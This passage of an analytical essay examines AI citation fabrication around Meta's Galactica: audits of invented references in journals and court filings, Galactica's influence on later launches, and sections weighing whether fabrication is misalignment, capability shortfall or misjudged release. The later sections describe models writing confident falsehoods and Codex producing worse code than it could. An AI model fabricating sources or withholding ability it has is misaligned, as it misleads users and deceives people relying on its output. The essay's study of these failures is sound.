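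Charlotin's database includes a case only if there is a legal decision about hallucinated content from generative AI. As he explains in beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases*, it doesn't cover all fake citations or all AI use in filings. It omits false citations that nobody noticed and those that a lawyer withdrew before the judge ruled on them. The total also depends on how hard courts and Charlotin look, and it can't show the share of briefs affected because nobody has compared it with the number of filings.

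AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a judge who fined a lawyer $1,000 over a filing with AI errors and sent him on a three-hour course on using AI in legal practice. "Ignorance of the risks of AI usage is no longer an excuse," the judge wrote. The judge still granted part of the lawyer's motion. Charlotin told AFP that this can happen when a client is right on the merits, even though the lawyer's credibility is "in tatters".

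The client in such a case may lose little, but others are harmed. Linda Kevins, a judge in New York, wrote in January 2026 that false citations waste the court's and the opposing party's time and money. They may also harm judges who are credited with opinions they never wrote. Black worried that scientists could be harmed in the same way.

Courts are better placed than journals to catch and punish fabricated references, because the opposing lawyer has a strong motive to look up every case and a judge can impose a fine within weeks. Some courts are also changing their rules. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions an American state rule that requires verification that the authorities cited in filings "exist and are accurately cited". Lawyers can't leave this check to specialised software, since a 2025 study found that legal research tools with retrieval hallucinated at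 rates of 17% to 33%.

### The two predictions against the record

Black was right that false references would enter real submissions and that reviewers would miss them. Invented titles have been easier to detect than he feared, because software can search for them. He also expected researchers to receive citations for papers they hadn't written. Zhao and colleagues found that the names in fabricated references are 22% less likely than usual to match a real author. Those that do match belong to scientists with 69% more publications than the authors in comparable real references, so the false credit goes mainly to people who are already prominent.

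Black's description of this as an era of "deep scientific fakes" is stronger than the evidence so far supports. In most of the archives, fewer than one reference in 200 appears to be fabricated. He had also predicted, as The Decoder reported, that realistic but wrong text would influence how people think, which can't be tested by counting references.

LeCun's reply was defensible as a description of 2022, though it was a poor guide to later years. Neither large audit shows an increase before 2023, and the biomedical rate stayed flat until mid-2024. The steep rise began about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Topaz's team attributes the delay partly to the 100 to 200 days between submission and publication, and Zhao and colleagues suspect that later tools, which search for and compile references by themselves, contributed. If either explanation is right, the lack of an increase in the first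 year or two after a tool's release is weak evidence that the tool is harmless.

If LeCun meant deliberate deception, the evidence is mixed. In biomedicine, Topaz's team found two authors with 15 fabricated references across 11 papers in one surgical journal, a pattern that suggests a paper mill, a business that sells manuscripts. In the team's study of the physical sciences, engineering and computing, 27 papers contained more than a third of all the fabrications. But most of the affected papers had only one or two, which fits careless use better than fraud, and Black's prediction required only carelessness.

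Nobody has measured the harm from fabricated references. In biomedicine, they were 57% more common in review articles than in other papers, and clinical guidelines often rely on reviews. Topaz fears that treatment decisions could rest on studies that never existed, but in its audits his team didn't trace any fabricated reference to a guideline or a patient. An author may also add a false reference to a true statement they already knew and wanted a source for. Zhao and colleagues think authors more often cite real works for claims those works don't support, and their count leaves out these citations.

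## How the episode affected later launches

### The application form for LLaMA

On 24 February 2023, a little over three months after the Galactica demo closed, Meta announced LLaMA, a set of four base models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. Unlike Galactica, LLaMA had no public web demo. In *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), Meta offered the models under a noncommercial licence and promised access "on a case-by-case basis" to academics, industrial laboratories and people in government and civil society. Applicants had to fill in a form.

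When someone asked LeCun why, he blamed the reaction to Galactica. He said that the last time Meta had made a language model available to everyone, people "threw vitriol at our face" and said it would destroy the fabric of society. His reply, reported by VentureBeat, is the clearest statement by anyone at Meta that Galactica influenced a later launch. Pineau said more generally that Meta had applied the lessons to its next generation of models. She added that if she were releasing Galactica again, "we would just manage the release".

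But Meta had already offered OPT-175B, its general-purpose model, on almost the same terms as LLaMA six months before Galactica. Meta's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) and the LLaMA announcement both justify a noncommercial licence with the phrase "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse", and both list the same groups of eligible people. By late July 2022, Meta had received more than 4,500 requests for OPT-175B and granted access to 668 entities in 49 countries (Meta, 2022). According to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, a Meta spokesperson later described LLaMA's release as "consistent with how we have shared previous large language models". That description fits OPT-175B but not Galactica, whose weights anyone could download.

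The New York Times (2023) reported other reasons for caution within Meta. LeCun's researchers in Paris had a model called Genesis ready to release, but the legal and policy teams objected, reminding Mark Zuckerberg of the uproar over hate speech and misinformation on Meta's platforms and the scrutiny after the 2016 election. Jennifer Newstead, the chief legal officer, warned that open release could attract regulators who were already watching the company. None of the objections in the Times account refers to Galactica. Zuckerberg wanted to release a project quickly after ChatGPT's success, so Meta renamed the model LLaMA and released it to 4,000 outside researchers.

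LeCun's explanation is first-hand, but he gave it as a retort to people complaining about the form, and Meta would quite possibly have used one anyway. LLaMA looks more like a return to Meta's usual practice for its largest models after an exception for Galactica. The episode may have had more influence on what Meta left out. TechYes noted at the launch that LLaMA was "not a system that anyone can talk to". Meta also did not claim that LLaMA could write papers. It acknowledged that the model hallucinated and presented this as a reason for researchers to study it. Both changes would address the complaints about Galactica, though nobody at Meta has publicly said that this was their purpose.

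### The leak and Llama 2

The restriction lasted a week. On 3 March, someone posted a link to LLaMA's weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and copies spread quickly. Meta did not deny the leak and sent takedown requests, including one to GitHub. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, said in CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* that LLaMA was now "in the worst place of all", because most of the public still couldn't easily get it but every malicious actor could.

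Meta could have foreseen this. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023), published the month LLaMA launched, called access limits on downloadable models unreliable because researchers share files and the developer can't monitor them. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers, and the weights leaked 12 days later. Solaiman still thought access limits were worthwhile because they make sharing harder. A developer can switch off a model that runs only on its own servers, as Meta did with the Galactica demo, but can't recall weights that people have downloaded.

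Concerns about the leak had little to do with fabrication. CyberScoop warned of spam, disinformation and malware, and researchers at Stanford showed that LLaMA could easily produce racist material. In June, two American senators wrote to Zuckerberg, calling Meta's approach risky and comparing it unfavourably with OpenAI's handling of ChatGPT. Galactica's weights had been freely available since November 2022, but the outcry over that model had concerned its demo. If the form was a response to Galactica, it restricted access to weights, which were the part of Galactica's release that had caused Meta the least trouble.

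Meta dropped the research-only limit within five months, releasing Llama 2 in July 2023 for commercial use as well. Fortune (2023) reported that outside testers had tried to provoke harmful output before the release, and a usage policy banned applications such as crime and warfare. Meta also issued a responsible-use guide, which Pineau had named as something Galactica lacked. The guide is therefore the most specific change that someone at Meta has connected with the episode. But the LLaMA leak and the senators' letter came between Galactica and Llama 2, and either would have been reason enough to publish a guide.

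These measures mostly address misuse. A ban on criminal applications does not help a scientist who asks for a reference and gets an invented one. A guide can advise developers to check a model's output before they build a product on it, but cannot make them do it. Fast Company Middle East contrasted Galactica's withdrawal with the release of Llama 2, for which Meta was "making no such apologies", although LeCun acknowledged that giving the technology away carried a risk of abuse.

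### ChatGPT compared with Galactica

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, 13 days after Meta closed the Galactica demo, and it had more than a million users within five days. ChatGPT also fabricated references. In Walters and Wilder's test, the GPT-3.5 version fabricated more than half of the references it gave. Early users noticed the general problem, which a report at the time summed up in its title, *More Plausible Text, Familiar Failings*. Some schools banned ChatGPT, mostly over cheating, but OpenAI kept it online.

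The two launches differed in several ways:

| | Galactica | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Base model with some task prompts in its training text | GPT-3.5 model with post-training on dialogues and human preferences |
| Form | A request, then a finished text | A conversation |
| Stated purpose | Papers, reviews, wiki articles and answers about science | A research preview to collect feedback |
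| Warnings | On the website and with every output | On the first screen and in the launch post |
| Intended users | Mainly scientists | Anyone |
| Company | Meta, widely distrusted since 2016 | OpenAI, much less known to the public |

ChatGPT's post-training probably prevented some embarrassing outputs. OpenAI's launch post (2022) compares two models' responses to a request to describe Christopher Columbus's arrival in the US in 2015. The older InstructGPT wrote that Columbus was very excited to be there. ChatGPT pointed out that he died in 1506, then described how he might have reacted. A model that can identify false premises is less likely to produce a serious-sounding history of bears in space, the kind of output that made Galactica notorious. But this ability helps little with ordinary requests for references, which contain no false premise.

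ChatGPT's conversational form may have made its errors seem less serious. A user could object to an answer and get another, whereas Galactica produced complete articles with section headings and references, like a published source. Galactica's stated purpose also mattered, because Meta had advertised it for scientific writing, so a fabricated citation was a failure at its main task. Someone who used ChatGPT to fix a program or write a poem might never see a fabricated citation.

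The warnings are a less likely explanation, because both systems had them. ChatGPT's first screen listed its limitations next to its capabilities, including that it might "occasionally generate incorrect or misleading information", according to The Hustle. OpenAI's post went further than a standard disclaimer. The first limitation it listed was that ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible but incorrect answers, and OpenAI explained that this was hard to fix partly because training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly. Meta's team had also described hallucination frankly, but in a paper and a model card, while LeCun promised in a tweet that Galactica would generate a paper with relevant references.

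Nick Turley, ChatGPT's head of product, has said that early users were comfortable with its limitations and knew to double-check its answers, but that most people aren't engineers and shouldn't have to do this. The scientists who tried Galactica did check, and they chose subjects they knew well enough to spot a false date or an unfamiliar paper at once. People who ask about subjects they don't know will miss many such errors, so ChatGPT's better reception may partly reflect errors that nobody noticed.

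### Company reputation as an explanation

Taylor thinks the company mattered most. He doubts that a better model would have saved Galactica, and he told Lambert that he wasn't sure RLHF would have either. In his view, the boom in language models "was never going to start at a big tech company". LeCun similarly told Forbes, as quoted by Business Insider, that people are very impressed by a tool like ChatGPT "if it doesn't come from a big tech company".

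Both men worked on or promoted Galactica, so they have an interest in blaming Meta's image. Other launches only partly fit that explanation. Meta's earlier chatbot BlenderBot told users that Donald Trump was still president and that Zuckerberg was creepy. Meta defended it and left it online, so a large company with a poor reputation could keep a faulty demo running. But few people took much interest in BlenderBot. LeCun said it was boring "because it was made safe", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023). If he is right, caution is another possible reason for failure.

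Microsoft is a stronger counterexample. In February 2023 it launched a version of its Bing search engine that used OpenAI's chat technology. Fortune (2023) reported immediate concerns about inappropriate responses, but Bing stayed online and attracted users. By then ChatGPT had made people familiar with chatbots and their mistakes, so the public might have received Bing differently in November 2022.

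Not having a bad reputation was also not enough to make a chatbot popular. OpenAI had shown one at Microsoft's developer conference earlier in 2022 and got almost no reaction, according to The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024).

Galactica failed and ChatGPT succeeded, but the two launches differed in several ways, so nobody can say which difference decided the outcome. Isolating the effect of reputation would require a case like Galactica released by a start-up or ChatGPT released by Meta. Chance also played a part. Taylor said that if history ran several times, Galactica would have succeeded in some of the runs, which is hard to reconcile with his claim about big companies.

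The outcomes also reflect the companies' decisions, not just the public's reaction. Meta closed Galactica's demo for reasons that remain unclear, while OpenAI kept ChatGPT running because it tolerated the criticism and had a fast-growing audience to weigh against it. We don't know whether the criticism of Galactica would have faded, or whether scientists would have found it useful, if Meta had kept it online for another month.

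### OpenAI's decision to launch

The Verge interviewed four members of the ChatGPT team two years after the launch and reported that Galactica's failure had added to their worries. The team already considered a chatbot a risky bet because none had succeeded before. Researchers Liam Fedus and Christina Kim recalled that some colleagues wanted to wait for something more polished, especially after other companies' bots had failed. Waiting would have been reasonable, since OpenAI was already developing GPT-4. John Schulman and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wanted an early release, and Schulman cast the deciding vote.

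This is the best evidence that Galactica affected discussions at OpenAI, but it was an argument for delay that OpenAI rejected. The timing also makes a large effect unlikely, because Schulman made the final decision with two weeks of November left, within a day or so of the Galactica takedown. The team then spent much of the remaining time looking for safety problems, but The Verge doesn't connect these tests with Galactica, and any developer would have needed them before a public launch.

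Other accounts of the decision give different reasons. Willison (2025) quotes a Forbes report that Altman and his colleagues had shelved the chatbot that autumn in favour of specialised tools. They changed their minds in November because the tools had failed to catch on inside the company and releases such as Stable Diffusion had energised the field. According to The Verge, the New York Times has reported that some employees feared competitors would release their chatbots first. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, recalled that executives spent an entire meeting debating the launch. In OODA Loop's *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap talks about ChatGPT launch*, he says people were unsure whether it was the right thing to do or "something worth our time".

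OpenAI had reasons unrelated to Galactica to keep expectations for ChatGPT low. In an internal poll, most employees guessed that it would get between 10,000 and 50,000 users, and Fedus recalled that it couldn't even do arithmetic. OpenAI called it a "low-key research preview" and announced it with a blog post and a single tweet from Altman. In the launch post, OpenAI credits experience with GPT-3 and with Codex, its programming model, for ChatGPT's safety measures and doesn't mention Galactica.

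### Google's caution and Bard

Google already had a conversational language model, LaMDA, when ChatGPT appeared. At a staff meeting in December 2022, employees asked whether the company had missed an opportunity. According to a CNBC report carried by Newsio (2022), Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and its head of AI, Jeff Dean, replied that mistakes would harm Google more because people have to trust its answers. Dean said that Google had to move "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the "reputational risk", as Entrepreneur reports. TechYes (2022) lists invented information among the problems that made Google's executives consider chatbots too immature for the public.

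Galactica was a recent example of this risk, but the remarks reported from the meeting don't mention it. Google's caution also predates Galactica. Solaiman's survey of releases from 2018 to 2022 found that Google and its sister company DeepMind accounted for more fully closed systems than anyone else. Large companies had also had a warning in 2016, when users got Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist messages and Microsoft took it offline in less than a day. According to The Decoder, LeCun similarly attributed the lack of ChatGPT-like products from Google and Meta to "major flaws" in the systems and to the companies having more to lose than "cash-hungry startups".

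The caution didn't last, and in February 2023 Google announced Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA. In its promotional material, Bard credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, which another telescope had taken in 2004. Galactica's critics would have recognised this kind of confident factual error. Mollman (2023) wrote that Google's staff wanted to know the company's plans after a "demoralizing" demo that month. Google continued with Bard, and in April Pichai told an interviewer that its hallucinations were "expected". In remarks that Fortune (2023) reproduces, he said that nobody in the field had solved the problem and that whether anyone could was "a matter of intense debate".

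Google's competition had changed between December and April, but its models were still unreliable. In January, according to the Philadelphia Inquirer article, employees at Meta and Google said ChatGPT was putting their companies under pressure to move faster, perhaps at the expense of safety. Galactica may have made other developers more careful about confident fabrication, but ChatGPT's popularity soon gave them a stronger reason to accept it.

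### Release practice in 2026

Developers now often give new models to a limited group first. OpenAI tried a version of this in 2019, when it released four sizes of GPT-2 over nine months. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that the gaps allowed time to study the risks of the smaller models before releasing larger ones. The developers of GROVER, another language model, took a similar approach. Staged release was therefore an established option when Meta launched Galactica in 2022.

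*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes a common form of this practice. The developer keeps the model on its own servers, starts with a few selected customers and adds more over time, so it can update or withdraw the model with little disruption if something goes wrong. The Galactica demo fit only part of this description. Meta was able to switch it off and did so, but it had opened the demo to everyone on the first day and had also published the model's weights.

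The literature on staged release doesn't trace the idea to Galactica. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), which proposes different levels of access, traces existing practice to Solaiman's scale from closed to open release, Shevlane's concept of structured access (in which a developer provides a model only through an interface it controls), and a paper by Seger and others on open-sourcing powerful models. Much of this work is about people who would misuse a capable model. An honest user who trusts a false reference is a different problem, and limiting access helps with it only if the developer uses the extra time to measure and reduce errors.

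Galactica's failure can't be credited with the publication of hallucination results either, because Meta's own launch paper already included a count of fabricated references, for a smaller version of the model, in an appendix. OpenAI's system cards now include a section on hallucination, and companies such as Artificial Analysis run independent tests. Someone choosing a model in 2026 can compare hallucination rates, which visitors to the Galactica site couldn't do.

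Companies also withheld models entirely before Galactica. Solaiman's examples include Google's image generator Imagen and DeepMind's language model Gopher, which the companies announced but kept closed to outsiders. Withholding a model protects the public from its errors but means only the developer can study them.

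## Misalignment, lack of capability or misjudged release

A company can restrict or withdraw a model without deciding what kind of fault it has, but it must identify the fault to fix it. If Galactica was misaligned, the natural remedy was further training. If it lacked knowledge, the remedy was a larger model or a search tool. If the release was misjudged, Meta needed to make different claims about the model and build a different website for it. Researchers also define misalignment in several ways, so the same fabricated citation can count as misalignment under one definition and a lack of capability under another.

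### Alignment as intent

In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano called a system intent aligned if it is trying to do what you want, and misaligned if it isn't. His stereotypical bad case is an AI that wants the distant future to contain a lot of paperclips, while humanity wants to flourish.

This definition leaves out errors of knowledge. A librarian who sends you to the wrong shelf because her catalogue is out of date is still trying to help, so she is aligned. A better catalogue would make her more useful but no better aligned. The same would be true of a language model that tried to give a real reference but misremembered the title.

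It is hard to say whether a base model tries to do anything for its user. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the OpenAI team behind Codex, the company's programming model, found it unclear to what extent such models have intentions. Given how OpenAI had trained Codex, though, the team thought it more natural to describe the model as trying to continue the prompt than as trying to be helpful. If that description is right, the model should follow confused code with more confused code even when it can write good code.

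Galactica learned in much the same way, and its article on the benefits of eating crushed glass fits the description. If Galactica was only trying to continue text, it was misaligned in everything it wrote, including the references it got right. If a base model can't be said to try to do anything, the definition doesn't apply. Either way, the definition doesn't distinguish an invented title from a correctly recalled one, because it classifies a system by its aim, which was the same both times.

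When Ernest Davis queried Galactica about the gravitational constant, it produced an article on a NASA satellite. If a human writer had done this, we could ask whether he had misunderstood the request or ignored it. Only a misunderstanding would be compatible with good intentions, and nothing in Galactica's article helps us choose between the two explanations.

### Ability that a model has but does not use

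The Codex team wanted a definition it could test. Informally, a system is misaligned if it is "capable" of a task we want it to do but "chooses" not to do it. If it lacks the ability, it is merely incompetent. The quotation marks are the team's own, and its more exact version avoids the word "chooses". A model is misaligned if it gives output B where the user would prefer output A, and

- the model is capable of giving A, and
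- the model is capable of telling situations where the user wants A from situations where the user wants B.

A model counts as capable of a task if a better prompt, a little extra training or a change to its internals can bring out the ability without adding a new one. It also counts if it can do another task that requires the same ability.

To apply this, the team used 158 programming problems and wrote solutions to 30 of them with subtle bugs, such as counting one step too few, that let a program run but give a wrong answer. The prompt for each new problem began with three correct solutions, three buggy ones or no examples. Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap grew with the size of the model. Telling Codex to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little. Since Codex did better after correct examples, the team concluded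 that it could write better code and was misaligned when it didn't.

The team discussed another explanation, that buggy examples made the model perform worse because they were unusual input. It considered this unlikely to matter much, because public code is full of such bugs. The second condition has weaker support, because the team assumed without testing that a little extra training would enable Codex to detect an instruction to write correct code.

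When Galactica fabricates a citation, the output the user would have preferred depends on the case. If a suitable paper exists and Galactica has stored its title, the user would prefer that title. Some of the demo's errors may have been cases like this. If Ross Taylor is right about the demo's temperature setting, the model sometimes gave the correct title the highest probability, but the software picked something else. By the letter of the Codex definition, the system was then misaligned, because it could have done better. That is an odd result, since the error came from a setting Meta's team had chosen.

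If no suitable paper exists, or Galactica hasn't stored one, the user would prefer a blank or an admission of ignorance. A few examples could presumably teach a model to leave a blank. The second condition, that the model can tell when the user wants a title and when they want a blank, is harder to meet because the model has to detect its own ignorance. Whether fabricated citations count as misalignment therefore depends on what models can detect about their own knowledge. Research has found useful signals of this in other models, but nobody appears to have looked for them in Galactica.

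The Codex team offered its conditions as sufficient but not necessary for misalignment, so failing to show that Galactica met them would not prove it was aligned.

Codex's bugs also have a different origin from Galactica's fabricated references. Codex reproduced a fault that was common in its training text, and its team suggested removing faulty code from that text, or labelling code by quality and then asking for the best. Meta had selected Galactica's corpus carefully, but the model still fabricated references. Published papers seldom contained invented references before 2023, so Galactica can't have copied the fault from them.

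The article on bears in space is closer to the Codex result, because the prompt contained a fault and the model continued in the same way. But scientific papers presumably contain very little about bears in space, so the explanation that the Codex team set aside, that strange input degrades a model's output, is more plausible here than it was for everyday programming errors.

### Behaviour and the training objective

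Other definitions of alignment leave out both intention and hidden ability. In 2021 Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic described an aligned assistant as one that is helpful, honest and harmless. A fabricated citation is unhelpful, and if the model writes it with no sign of doubt, it also fails the requirement to be honest about uncertainty. This definition suits users because they can judge an assistant by what it does without first working out what it could have done. But almost any mistake makes an assistant less helpful, so the definition can count every capability shortfall as misalignment.

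*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 sessions between developers and coding agents, defines "misalignment" more strictly, as a breakdown in the collaboration that needs correction or repair. The agent either fails to carry out an explicit instruction correctly or fails to infer what the developer meant beyond the literal words. Davis's gravity article would count as misalignment, whether Galactica misread the request or knew too little about the experiment.

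The analysis counts a breakdown only if the developer objects in the conversation. It excludes cases where the developer silently rejects the work or corrects it elsewhere, because the researchers can't observe them. The count would therefore omit invented references that the user never notices, which are the ones most likely to reach print. Users of the Galactica demo had no conversation in which to object, and posted their objections on Twitter.

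In their paper on InstructGPT, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI called the training objective of language models misaligned, because predicting the next token of a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Galactica's citation format is a clear example, because the model never learned from it to leave a reference blank, which a scientist would often have preferred.

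In this sense, however, every base model has a misaligned objective, so calling Galactica misaligned adds little to calling it a base model. The diagnosis does imply a remedy, post-training, which Meta's team had itself proposed as a next step. That remedy is incomplete, since ChatGPT had this kind of training and still fabricated references.

### Standards of truth that ignore intent

*Truthful AI* proposes judging AI statements without asking why a system made them. It calls a statement a negligent falsehood if the system could feasibly have recognised that it was unacceptably likely to be false. What counts as unacceptable can vary between fields, and a statement that is more likely true than not can still fail this standard if its wording suggests much more confidence.

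Galactica's references show why that last point matters. In Meta's appendix, the smaller version of the model got about 65% of references right for methods whose papers had between 100 and 499 mentions. A friend who is right 65% of the time does no harm by saying "I think it was by He". But a reference in a scientific paper has no "I think" and implies that the author has consulted the work, so 65% accuracy would be far too low.

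The same paper reserves "lie" for a false statement that is strongly optimised for the speaker's benefit, with little or no effort to make it true. Galactica's fabrications benefited nobody, so they were not lies in this sense. The paper, published in 2021, described GPT-3's falsehoods as mostly harmless, partly because GPT-3 was wrong so often that most people knew not to trust it, and partly because they were seldom both believable and important. But Galactica's fabricated references were believable, and Meta had recommended the model for scientific writing.

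*Truthful AI* also extends responsibility beyond the part of a system that produces the words. It compares a complex AI system to a company whose spokeswoman says something she believes but other staff know to be false. We might say the company has lied even though she hasn't. Similarly, if one company built most of an AI system, others could hold that company accountable for a falsehood whenever the system as a whole could clearly have avoided it.

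The comparison fits Meta closely, because the demo could have looked up each title in the team's own index and withheld any that were not listed. It would have withheld some real references too, but a system may always stay silent under the standard. A fabricated citation in the demo was therefore negligent.

It is harder to fault a model for a wrong citation, because checking whether the cited work supported the claim was much harder for AI in 2022. The standard is therefore more lenient on the error that readers have the most trouble catching.

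The article on bears fails the test, because AI of the time could recognise a false premise, as ChatGPT did with the one about Columbus. *Truthful AI* also divides responsibility for falsehoods between developers who don't optimise their systems for truth and people whose instructions cause the false statements. A user who asks for a history of bears in space is therefore partly responsible for the falsehoods in it.

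This standard does not depend on causes, so it can show that Meta's system was at fault but not whether the model needed more knowledge, different training or a catalogue.

### The charge of bullshit

Carl Bergstrom called Galactica a "random bullshit generator", and philosophers have since developed the charge, starting from Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit*. *The Polite Liar* (2025) summarises Frankfurt as saying that a liar has to know or believe what is true to conceal it, whereas a bullshitter is indifferent to how things are. This indifference makes a statement bullshit even if it happens to be true.

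Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied the concept of bullshit to ChatGPT in 2024. They distinguished hard bullshit, which is meant to mislead the audience about the speaker's motives, from soft bullshit, which involves indifference to truth but no hidden agenda. *Machine Bullshit* adopts this distinction as background for its own measurements. Galactica's articles are at most soft bullshit, since nothing suggests that the model had an agenda to hide.

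But indifference is an attitude, and a language model may have no attitudes. *The Polite Liar* avoids this problem by treating bullshit as a way of producing statements. Any process counts if it rewards statements for seeming convincing, regardless of their accuracy, so there can be "bullshit without bullshitter".

Galactica fits this description only partly. The penalty in its training took no account of truth, but the training did not reward the model for convincing anyone. It rewarded matching scientific text, most of which was presumably accurate, so the penalty favoured true statements wherever the text repeated them. An assistant trained on people's approval fits the description better, because its reward depends directly on whether an answer impresses someone. *Machine Bullshit* supports this with its finding that preference training is associated with greater indifference to truth.

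*Chatbot apologies* (2025) examines whether the charge of bullshit covers everything a chatbot writes. The paper accepts that chatbots can't make genuine assertions, which fits with calling their output bullshit. But people don't expect apologies to track the truth as assertions should, so condemning an apology for indifference to truth makes no sense. One could stretch Frankfurt's concept to include apologies, or adopt Cohen's 2006 alternative, which is based on the content of an utterance instead of the intent behind it. The paper leaves this choice open because it is mainly about whether chatbots can apologise.

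The point about apologies helps with Galactica because it makes the charge depend on the kind of text. The charge fits an invented reference well, since the whole purpose of a reference is to track the truth. It doesn't fit the poem about a sad goldfish that Galactica wrote for Ross Taylor's team. It may or may not fit a history of bears in space, depending on whether the user wanted history or comedy.

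The account's more serious weakness is that it also covers Galactica's correct statements. The model named the founder of Gravity Probe B by the same process it used to invent the date of his doctorate. If both statements are bullshit, readers have good reason to check everything the model writes. But the account doesn't explain why the model was right about famous papers so much more often than about obscure ones, or what a developer should change.

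### The case for a capability shortfall

The simplest explanation of a fabricated citation is that the model hasn't learned the right one. The theories about rare facts and limited memory support this, and so do most measurements of Galactica. Its citations were more accurate for famous works and in the larger versions of the model.

Codex showed the opposite trend. The gap between the code it wrote and the code it could write grew with its size, and OpenAI's team expected more data and training to widen it. The team studied alignment to find problems that greater capability would not solve. Greater capability does seem to solve the problem of missing references, at least in part. The comparison is inexact because Meta counted fabrications for only one model size, and a rise in correct answers doesn't show whether the remaining errors are invented papers or real ones cited in the wrong place.

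A capability shortfall also accounts for errors that involve no invented work, such as a wrong year for a transit of Venus.

However, a lack of knowledge explains only why the right title is missing, not why a false one appears in its place. A student needs no knowledge of the subject to leave an exam question blank. Two of OpenAI's assistants gave almost the same number of right answers to short factual questions, but one gave nearly three times as many false ones, which a difference in knowledge can't explain.

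A defender of this diagnosis can reply that noticing one's own ignorance is a skill too, and that Galactica may have lacked it. The answer then depends on whether training a model to abstain brings out an ability it already had or adds a new one. In the first case the earlier fabrications were misalignment in the Codex sense, and in the second they were incompetence.

The Codex team counts a model as already having an ability if extra training on much less text than the original training can bring it out. Galactica trained on 450 billion tokens. If it were given 100,000 example answers of 100 tokens each, the extra training would use 10 million tokens, or 1/45,000 as many. If that were enough to teach Galactica to leave unknown references blank, it would already have had the ability by this criterion.

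The amount of text probably does not deserve so much weight, because a short lesson can teach something new, such as the rules of a card game. Anthropic's early study of base models illustrates the problem, since its models could predict which questions they would get right only after extra training that adjusted the whole network. There is therefore a strong case that Galactica was unable to recall the right paper, but a much weaker one that it was unable to abstain.

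### The case for a deployment misjudgement

Scientists condemned Galactica as a tool for writing papers, but most of them accepted it as an object of study, and few complained that its weights stayed available. This suggests that much of the problem was the website and the promises on it.

*Truthful AI* supports this distinction. It recommends different standards for different uses, with stricter ones for a system that gives legal information than for one that recommends television programmes. It also allows researchers to build and study untruthful systems, which pose little risk if they interact only with their developers. On this diagnosis, the fabrication was a known property of a research model, and the mistake was to recommend it for work in which a single invented reference can discredit the author.

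Sixteen months before the demo, OpenAI's *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* warned that Codex could suggest code that looked correct but didn't do what the user intended, which could affect novices in particular. The paper described telling users about a model's limitations as straightforward, but said developers needed experiments to find out how to keep users vigilant in practice. It also predicted that the problem would get harder as models improved, because people rely more on a tool that is usually right. Its suggestions included careful interface design, controls on output, and restrictions that keep a model out of high-stakes uses it isn't suited for.

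Of the items on that list, Meta provided the documentation and a filter for sensitive words. But its interface encouraged people to request wiki articles and literature reviews, which were among the tasks the model did worst.

Meta's defenders can argue that the demo carried warnings and that a developer learns a great deal from letting people try a model. They can also argue that critics may be judging Meta by the public's reaction, since OpenAI released an assistant that also invented references and won a huge audience. The warnings are a weak defence if, as the Codex team thought, nobody knew how to make warnings work. The comparison with OpenAI is a stronger defence, but it doesn't show that Meta's release was sound, because a popular launch can also be misjudged.

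A deeper objection to this diagnosis is that the way a company releases a model affects who relies on it and how much, but not its tendency to fabricate. If the website had made more modest claims, Galactica would still have written invented titles after the citation marker, though for fewer people. Since then, general-purpose assistants that nobody advertised as authors of scientific papers have invented references that ended up in published articles and court filings.

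The objection is compatible with the diagnosis, because a release can only be misjudged if the model has some fault. Whether that fault counts as misalignment also depends on how the system is defined. If "Galactica" means the network alone, the missing title check was a decision by Meta's staff. If it means the whole demo, including the software around the network, the system failed to use an available means of avoiding a fabricated citation, which comes close to what the Codex team calls misalignment.

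### Three outputs compared

The table compares the definitions using three examples: the article on bears in space that David Chapman requested, the nonexistent computer vision paper that Galactica credited to a real researcher in Michael Black's test, and a real paper cited in the wrong place, a common error in Meta's own citation tests.

| | Bears in space | Invented paper, real scientist | Real paper, wrong place |
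|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Misaligned if the model was only trying to continue text, otherwise no verdict | Same | Same |
| Unused ability | Aligned if the user wanted a spoof, uncertain if not | Depends on whether the model could detect that it knew no title | Depends on whether another prompt or setting produces the right paper |
| Helpful, honest and harmless | Dishonest unless the reader takes it as fiction | Unhelpful and overconfident | Unhelpful, and overconfident if the model was unsure |
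| Breakdown that the user corrects | No, if the user got what he wanted | Yes, if the user notices | Yes, but the user is less likely to notice |
| Training objective | Misaligned | Misaligned | Misaligned |
| Negligent falsehood | Yes, with some responsibility on the user | Yes, because a title search would have caught it | Probably not in 2022 |
| Soft bullshit | Yes, unless it is fiction | Yes | Yes |
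| Capability shortfall | Possibly, in recognising a false premise | Yes for recall, unknown for abstaining | Probably, unless the temperature caused it |
| Deployment misjudgement | Weak case, because the prompt was a provocation | Strong case | Strong case, because readers seldom catch it |

The definitions based on intent and on the training objective give the same result in every column, and would do so even for a perfect reference, because they classify the model or its training rather than individual outputs. Identifying what was wrong with a particular output requires one of the other definitions.

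Whether the article about bears was a failure depends mostly on whose wishes count. Chapman presumably wanted to see whether the model would go along with his prompt, and it did. Someone who later found the article without the prompt would have wanted the truth. The article is acceptable under definitions that refer to the user's preferences, but not under *Truthful AI*, which compares it with the facts.

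People agree most about the invented paper. No user who asks about a computer vision method wants a made-up paper, and a search for the title would have shown that it didn't exist. The only serious doubt, which comes from the Codex definition, is about evidence, and a test on Galactica's public weights could reduce it.

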